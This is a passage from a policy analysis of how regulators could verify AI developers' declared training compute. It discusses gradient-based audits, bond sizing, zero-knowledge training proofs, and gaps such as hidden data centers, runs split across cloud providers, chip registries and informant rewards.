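Honest reruns on different types of chip don't match exactly, as EigenAI's developers also found, so Su and colleagues allow a tolerance. Their check compares gradients, the numbers that determine how training adjusts each parameter. They measured how far gradients differ between honest runs on ten types of chip, then tampered with 200 of every 1,000 intervals in training runs for four language and image models. The check caught every tampered interval and rejected no honest ones. It also stopped an attacker who knew the tolerance and tried to stay within it.

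In separate tests with a stricter tolerance, the check rejected at most 0.433 percent of honest training steps. When Su and colleagues set the tolerance on one dataset and used it on another, the check rejected up to 1.1 percent of honest intervals. One failure is enough to lose the deposit, so if the committee checks 25 intervals and each has an independent 1.1 percent chance of failing, an honest provider fails the audit 24 percent of the time. The tolerance therefore has to be set using training very similar to the declared run.

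The detection rate for a whole run also depends on how many intervals the committee checks. In the main example, it checks 25 of 500. A provider that cheats in a tenth of the intervals has about a 93 percent chance of being caught, but one that cheats in a single interval has only a 5 percent chance. Checking 5 percent of the intervals adds 14.3 percent to the cost of computation.

Su and colleagues' deposit rule extends the basic deterrence condition:

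deposit > (S + (1 − p) × V) ÷ (p − a) − R

Here S is the training cost that cheating saves, V is any further benefit if the cheating succeeds, and R is the payment the provider loses after a failed audit; p and a are again the detection and false-alarm rates. For a small fine-tuning job, they calculate a deposit of $493 if the committee checks 5 percent of intervals and $2,436 if it checks 1 percent. These amounts seem to leave out false alarms. At the 0.5 percent false-alarm rate that Su and colleagues suggest, the second deposit would roughly double. A developer that trains its own model has no customer's payment to lose, so its bond would have to supply the whole penalty.

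OVIG would suit a bond against over-declaration, because a provider can't get paid for training steps it skipped. But it doesn't show that the provider ran nothing else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes narrowing this gap by having the verifier's devices hash and timestamp all data entering or leaving a data center. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic.

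### Proofs that keep the model secret

Under OVIG, the committee receives the training data and the model, which leading developers are unlikely to accept. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this disclosure, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Shavit judged such proofs too inefficient for large training runs, but Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that a different design could make them practical.

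Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, its starting parameters and its data. During training, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results, while the verifier's devices hash the messages between servers. The verifier then picks random steps, and the developer proves that its chips carried them out as declared. The proofs also include a running total of operations and show that it stays below a stated limit.

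This design addresses under-declaration directly. A model larger than declared would not match the published hashes, and extra training steps would produce extra messages between servers. If a developer trained on more data than it declared, some steps would use examples that the published hash of its dataset does not cover. Seven random checks would have a 99 percent chance of catching a developer that used twice the declared data. If it used only 10 percent more, the same chance would require 49 checks.

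Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the system would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making chips add numbers in a fixed order so that results are exactly repeatable. If the check covered only total compute, the proofs would cost $15,000 to $25,000, but the developer would still have to pay for repeatability.

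These are forecasts for a system that nobody has built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. Nobody has yet produced such a proof for the backward pass of a full language model, and they acknowledge that they would have to redesign the system if this fails. The system also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or models like DeepSeek-V3 that use only some of their parameters for each token.

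A failed proof would be stronger evidence than a power alarm, but it should still lead to an investigation before the bond is forfeited. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 silent hardware errors in a run the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, and each one looks the same as tampering.

### Whether totals are worth checking

Cankaya expects that verifying only a model's total training compute, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to prevent covert AI development. An agreement between rival states might allow only approved models, ban certain uses or require that humans can follow a model's reasoning, and a total gives little evidence of whether a developer has met any of these terms. A developer could truthfully declare 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that such an agreement forbids. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every piece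 of work the chips perform.

The objection is persuasive for a treaty of that kind but weaker for the laws now in place. The European, Californian and New York laws all use compute thresholds, so the total is what a regulator needs to know. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues name these thresholds as the immediate use for their proofs. A proof that the total stayed below 10^25 FLOP would also reveal much less about a developer's business than a record of every workload would.

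## Undeclared sites and training split across facilities

The tests described so far examine a model or data center the tester already knows about. They can fail if a developer trains at a site nobody has found, if outsiders can't tell which company used a known site, or if a developer splits one training run across several sites or cloud companies. In three months, a site small enough to escape notice could perform thirty times as much computation as the European threshold. A registry of AI chips would have to be almost complete to rule out such a run, so the best chance of exposing one may be to reward employees who report it.

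### What a test of declared compute leaves open

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the task of checking large-scale computing into four subgoals. A verifier has to establish that:

1. the developer did the work it declared
2. the declared work complies with the rules
3. nobody did large undeclared work in known data centers
4. nobody has a hidden data center, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could do such work

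Comparing a declaration with an outside estimate tests only whether the declared figure is accurate. An accurate figure shows whether the declared training is below 10^25 FLOP, but not whether the developer also used undeclared sites or split training across facilities. Power meters can help at known sites but not at hidden ones. Erben and colleagues also treat checking declared amounts and searching for undeclared runs as separate tasks.

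A developer that wants to cheat will choose the route with the lowest risk, so the weakest check roughly determines the scheme's detection rate. Suppose meters and inspections catch 78 percent of hidden runs at known sites, but the chance of finding an unknown site is 5 percent. With a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the bond then has to be 25 times the gain from cheating instead of 1.3 times.

A developer could also combine small violations. If it hid 6 × 10^24 FLOP at a known site and another 6 × 10^24 at an unknown one, each amount would be below the European threshold but the total would exceed it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests leaving a safety margin for such cases, for example by setting the limit for each kind of violation at half the overall limit.

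Proving that no other training took place is harder than proving that a particular run did. Harack, Trager and colleagues list this unequal burden of proof among the main challenges of checking AI agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance*. One undeclared run disproves a developer's promise that there were none, but finding nothing at 99 of 100 sites doesn't confirm it. Honest companies would often be unable to recover their bonds if they had to prove the negative, while well-hidden runs would go unpenalized if the tester had to prove a violation.

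A bond could partly avoid this problem by covering a complete list of the developer's sites, chips and rental contracts. The tester would still have to find an unlisted contract, but a single one would show that the list was false, without anyone having to estimate how many operations the chips performed.

### Sites that nobody has found

Epoch AI starts its search for data centers with news reports and announcements, so it can miss sites that appear in neither. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power. In November 2025, Epoch AI's map covered about 15 percent of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide. Most of the rest was probably not secret, since Epoch AI was still adding large sites, but a tester who relied on the map would have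 missed it.

A site just below 100 MW is far larger than a developer needs to cross the legal thresholds. Epoch AI's August figures for Colossus 2 give a ratio of chips to power, which we can apply to a 90 MW site with equally modern chips:

- 1.112 million H100-equivalents ÷ 946 MW = 1,175 per MW
- 1,175 × 90 MW = about 106,000 H100-equivalents
- 106,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.78 million seconds = 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP

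The last line assumes 90 days of training with 16-bit numbers at 40 percent utilization. The total is about thirty times the European threshold and three times the American one. Using 8-bit numbers could double the total. With 16-bit numbers, about 3,250 H100-equivalents drawing less than 3 MW could reach 10^25 FLOP in the same time.

Hiding such a site from satellites is easier than hiding the purchase. At Epoch AI's average cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, the 90 MW site would cost about $3.4 billion, mostly for computers and networks. Even the 3 MW site would cost about $100 million. Suppliers, lenders and tax authorities would have records of purchases this large, although the records might name an unfamiliar company.

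### Known sites with unknown users

A tester who has measured a data center perfectly may still not know who used it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, and the contract for a particular site is sometimes secret. Three companies share the chips at Colossus 2, so even an exact total for the site would not show how much compute each one used.

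Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers had at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The table gives these estimates in millions of H100-equivalents, with 90 percent intervals.

| Developer | Low | Median | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.25 | 1.74 | 2.19 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.01 | 1.58 | 2.55 | 2.5 |
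| Anthropic | 0.84 | 1.19 | 1.72 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.64 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 1.3 |

The intervals are widest for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory. Their parent companies have very large stocks of chips, and outsiders don't know how the companies divide those chips among the laboratories, cloud customers and other products. OpenAI's interval is narrower, probably because OpenAI has published the total power of its computers, which was 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

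The uncertainty is huge compared with a legal threshold. The two ends of the interval for Google DeepMind differ by about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough to perform 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilization, or 470 times the European threshold. Even a precise figure would cover all of the developer's activities, not just training. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and the rest to serve customers.

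### One training run across several sites

Large developers already train across several buildings for ordinary reasons, so a split run is not by itself a sign of evasion. According to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), a cluster of more than 100,000 chips inevitably occupies several data center buildings. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 were each trained across several data centers, and that the companies have not published the distances between them.

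Training is usually split across sites by giving each one a copy of the model and a different share of the data. The sites regularly combine what their copies have learned, so they need a fast connection. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW training run across 23 sites joined by 4,800 km of optical fiber. It calculates that training would take at most 5 percent longer and that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power.

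Newer methods need much less communication because each site trains alone for many steps before the copies are combined. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which ordinary links between data centers can provide. In separate tests, Gemma 4 models trained with this method scored 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for conventional training. These results show that training across distant sites lowers quality only slightly at this scale, but the leading models are far larger.

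Such runs can also continue when a site goes offline. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the technical paper behind Douillard's article, simulates 2.4 million chips that each fail about once a year. Chips split into sixteen independent groups spent 86 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 40 percent for chips in a single group. A regulator that closed one site might therefore only slow the run.

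Efficiency falls when a run uses many small sites connected by the ordinary internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that splitting a run among eight sites reduces quality as much as losing a third of the compute. With 10,000 sites, a developer might need six times the compute of a central run, though this is an extrapolation. The largest internet-based runs at the end of 2025 used about a thousandth of the compute of the leading models, and Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade.

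Published runs using this family of methods are much closer to the European threshold than to the frontier. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP for the largest, Covenant-72B, which is about a twentieth of the threshold. Epoch AI found that such runs had been growing about twentyfold a year. If that continued, one would reach the threshold about a year after Covenant-72B.

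Rahman simulated a developer that avoids a proposed treaty by using only sites too small to require registration. The hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $31 million, roughly three times as much as in a single data center. For 10^26 FLOP it would cost $3.8 billion, more than 120 times as much for ten times the compute. The larger run would also produce a model only as good as one trained efficiently in a single data center with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Hiding a run this way is therefore fairly cheap near the European threshold but very expensive near the American one.

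These estimates of lost efficiency are uncertain because the simulation extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. They also assume that the developer has up to two years and must keep every site very small. The European and American laws set thresholds for models rather than sites, so a developer today could use a few ordinary data centers and lose much less efficiency.

Splitting a run across facilities doesn't lower the figure a developer has to declare, because the European rules count the total wherever the chips are. But it can leave each cloud company with records of only part of the run. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, rented in equal shares from five cloud companies. Each company has records of only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, while the total is four times the threshold. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring.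 They consider it hard to detect unless cloud companies share information.

### Which remedy addresses which failure

Of the five remedies below, only rewards for informants address all three failures directly:

| Remedy | Undiscovered site | Unknown users | Split run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds on cloud companies | No | Yes | If regulators combine their records |
| Identity checks on customers | No | Yes | If regulators combine their records |
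| One bond for affiliated companies | Only if someone finds the site | Partly | Yes, within one corporate group |
| Chip registry | Yes, for registered chips | Shows the owner but not always the user | Shows how many chips a group owns |
| Rewards for informants | Yes | Yes | Yes, especially if many people are involved |

A bond on a cloud company could cover the accuracy of its customer records. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cloud companies already record each customer's chip type and chip-hours for billing. The paper also describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies to issue warnings as a customer's chip-hours approach a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. A regulator could add up each customer's chip-hours across all cloud companies and compare the total with the customer's declaration. In the example with five companies,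 this would reveal the full 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

Two sets of records also help decide who should lose money. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a cloud company should report violations on its own machines. Suspicion would then fall on the customer, or on the cloud company if it failed to report a violation it should have noticed. A bond could follow the same rule, with the cloud company forfeiting its deposit for false or missing records but not for a customer's lies about how it used the chips.

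The cloud company's bond can be fairly small if the company gains only rent. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilization, which costs $14 million at $2 an hour. With a 50 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate, a bond of about $29 million would outweigh that entire payment. But if a false declaration is worth $500 million to the customer, the customer could pay the cloud company to falsify its records. The two bonds together would then have to reach about $1.02 billion, the same amount as for a developer acting alone.

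Cloud records are weaker evidence when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as Google DeepMind and Google's cloud business do. These records don't cover chips that a developer keeps in its own buildings.

### Companies that look unrelated

A developer could also rent chips through several subsidiaries, so that each risks only its own bond. Regulators can remove this advantage by requiring one declaration and one bond for all companies under common control. An undeclared run at any subsidiary would then put the whole group's bond at risk.

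Under such a rule, splitting a run across sites can increase the risk of punishment. Suppose a tester has a 2 percent chance of finding each hidden site and linking it to the group, independently of the others. The chance of linking at least one site to the group is then 2 percent for a run at one site and about 45 percent for a run split across 30. If the tester finds a site but can't show who controls it, nobody loses a bond.

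Identity checks can provide that link. Banks already have to verify their customers' identities, and similar rules would require cloud companies to record a customer's beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), its key staff and the purpose of the work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes such checks as straightforward for a single cloud company. Coordinating them across companies is harder, because a customer that one company rejects can divide its work among others, possibly in other countries.

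Common control also doesn't work as a criterion when nobody controls the project. Kryś and colleagues reserve the term decentralized training for projects in which many people contribute chips without a central coordinator. They say no project was fully decentralized in 2025, but some startups aim for it. A bond needs an identifiable depositor, and such a project might have none. Epoch AI calculates that a network with the peak computing power of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That would exceed the European threshold, although Folding@home's mix of home computers would be much less suitable for training a large model.

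### Counting chips instead of buildings

A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and where it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could count chips at the factory and later confirm that they had not left their declared sites. Tracking also works when a developer spreads its chips over many buildings. Rahman points out that split training wastes compute, so it needs more chips and is harder to do without leaving a gap in the registry.

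The registry would have to be nearly complete, though. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. If the registry missed 1 percent of them, the missing 157,000 could, in one place, perform 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, almost fifty times the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. To rule out a run at that threshold in the same period, the registry could miss no more than about one chip in 5,000.

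Smuggling would make that level of accuracy hard to reach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that tracking chips through inspections depends on preventing smuggling, and Rahman warns that a developer could add older, unregistered chips to a run on registered ones. Future chips could prove their location by answering signals from servers at known places, but most chips now in use can't do this and will remain useful for years.

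Bonds on chip owners could make the registry more accurate, but bonds alone can't deter a secret training run. About 3,250 H100s can perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. For the bond to outweigh a $500 million gain at a 50 percent detection rate, the owner would have to deposit about $314,000 per chip, more than twelve times the $25,000 price Rahman assumes for an H100. A smaller deposit could still discourage owners from selling chips to smugglers, because the profit per chip from smuggling is much lower than from a secret training run.

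Rahman recommends that the registry's size limit depend on a cluster's memory as well as its speed. In the simulation, this would raise the cost of a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP by about half and require about five times as many sites to produce an equally good model. More sites mean more purchases and more staff, which gives investigators more chances to find one of the sites.

### Rewards for informants

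An undeclared site needs people to buy, install and maintain its chips, and any of them might reveal it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. A bill called the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would apply this approach to illegal exports of AI chips. Rahman, who reported in May 2026 that the Senate had passed the bill, recommends a similar program for unauthorized training runs.

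Forfeited bonds could pay for the rewards. Ten percent of a $1.02 billion bond would be $102 million, enough to compensate most employees for losing their careers. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a more general system called fine-insured bounties. Whoever proves an offense collects the fine as a bounty, and everyone must carry insurance that pays the fine if they are convicted. The insurer therefore has a reason to monitor its clients. A compute bond resembles this insurance, except that the developer puts up the money itself.

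Informants could reduce the necessary bond considerably. Suppose 50 people know about a hidden run and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it. There is a 39 percent chance that at least one will. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a bond of $1.3 billion would then deter a lie worth $500 million, compared with $12.5 billion at a detection rate of 5 percent. If 500 people knew, at least one would almost certainly report it.

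Real employees are not independent, because a company can choose loyal staff and tell most of them nothing about the declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear for this reason. These programs are also less effective against governments, which can threaten informants and their families. An ordinary company trying to avoid a reporting duty has much less power over its staff and still needs people who understand how much compute its models used.

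Large rewards can also tempt employees to forge records, or to wait for a small violation to grow before reporting it. The person who prepares a declaration could leave out a training run on purpose and then claim the reward. A regulator should require evidence that it can check against outside records, and refuse to pay anyone who caused the violation. It could also let a developer correct an honest omission for a small fee before an informant comes forward.
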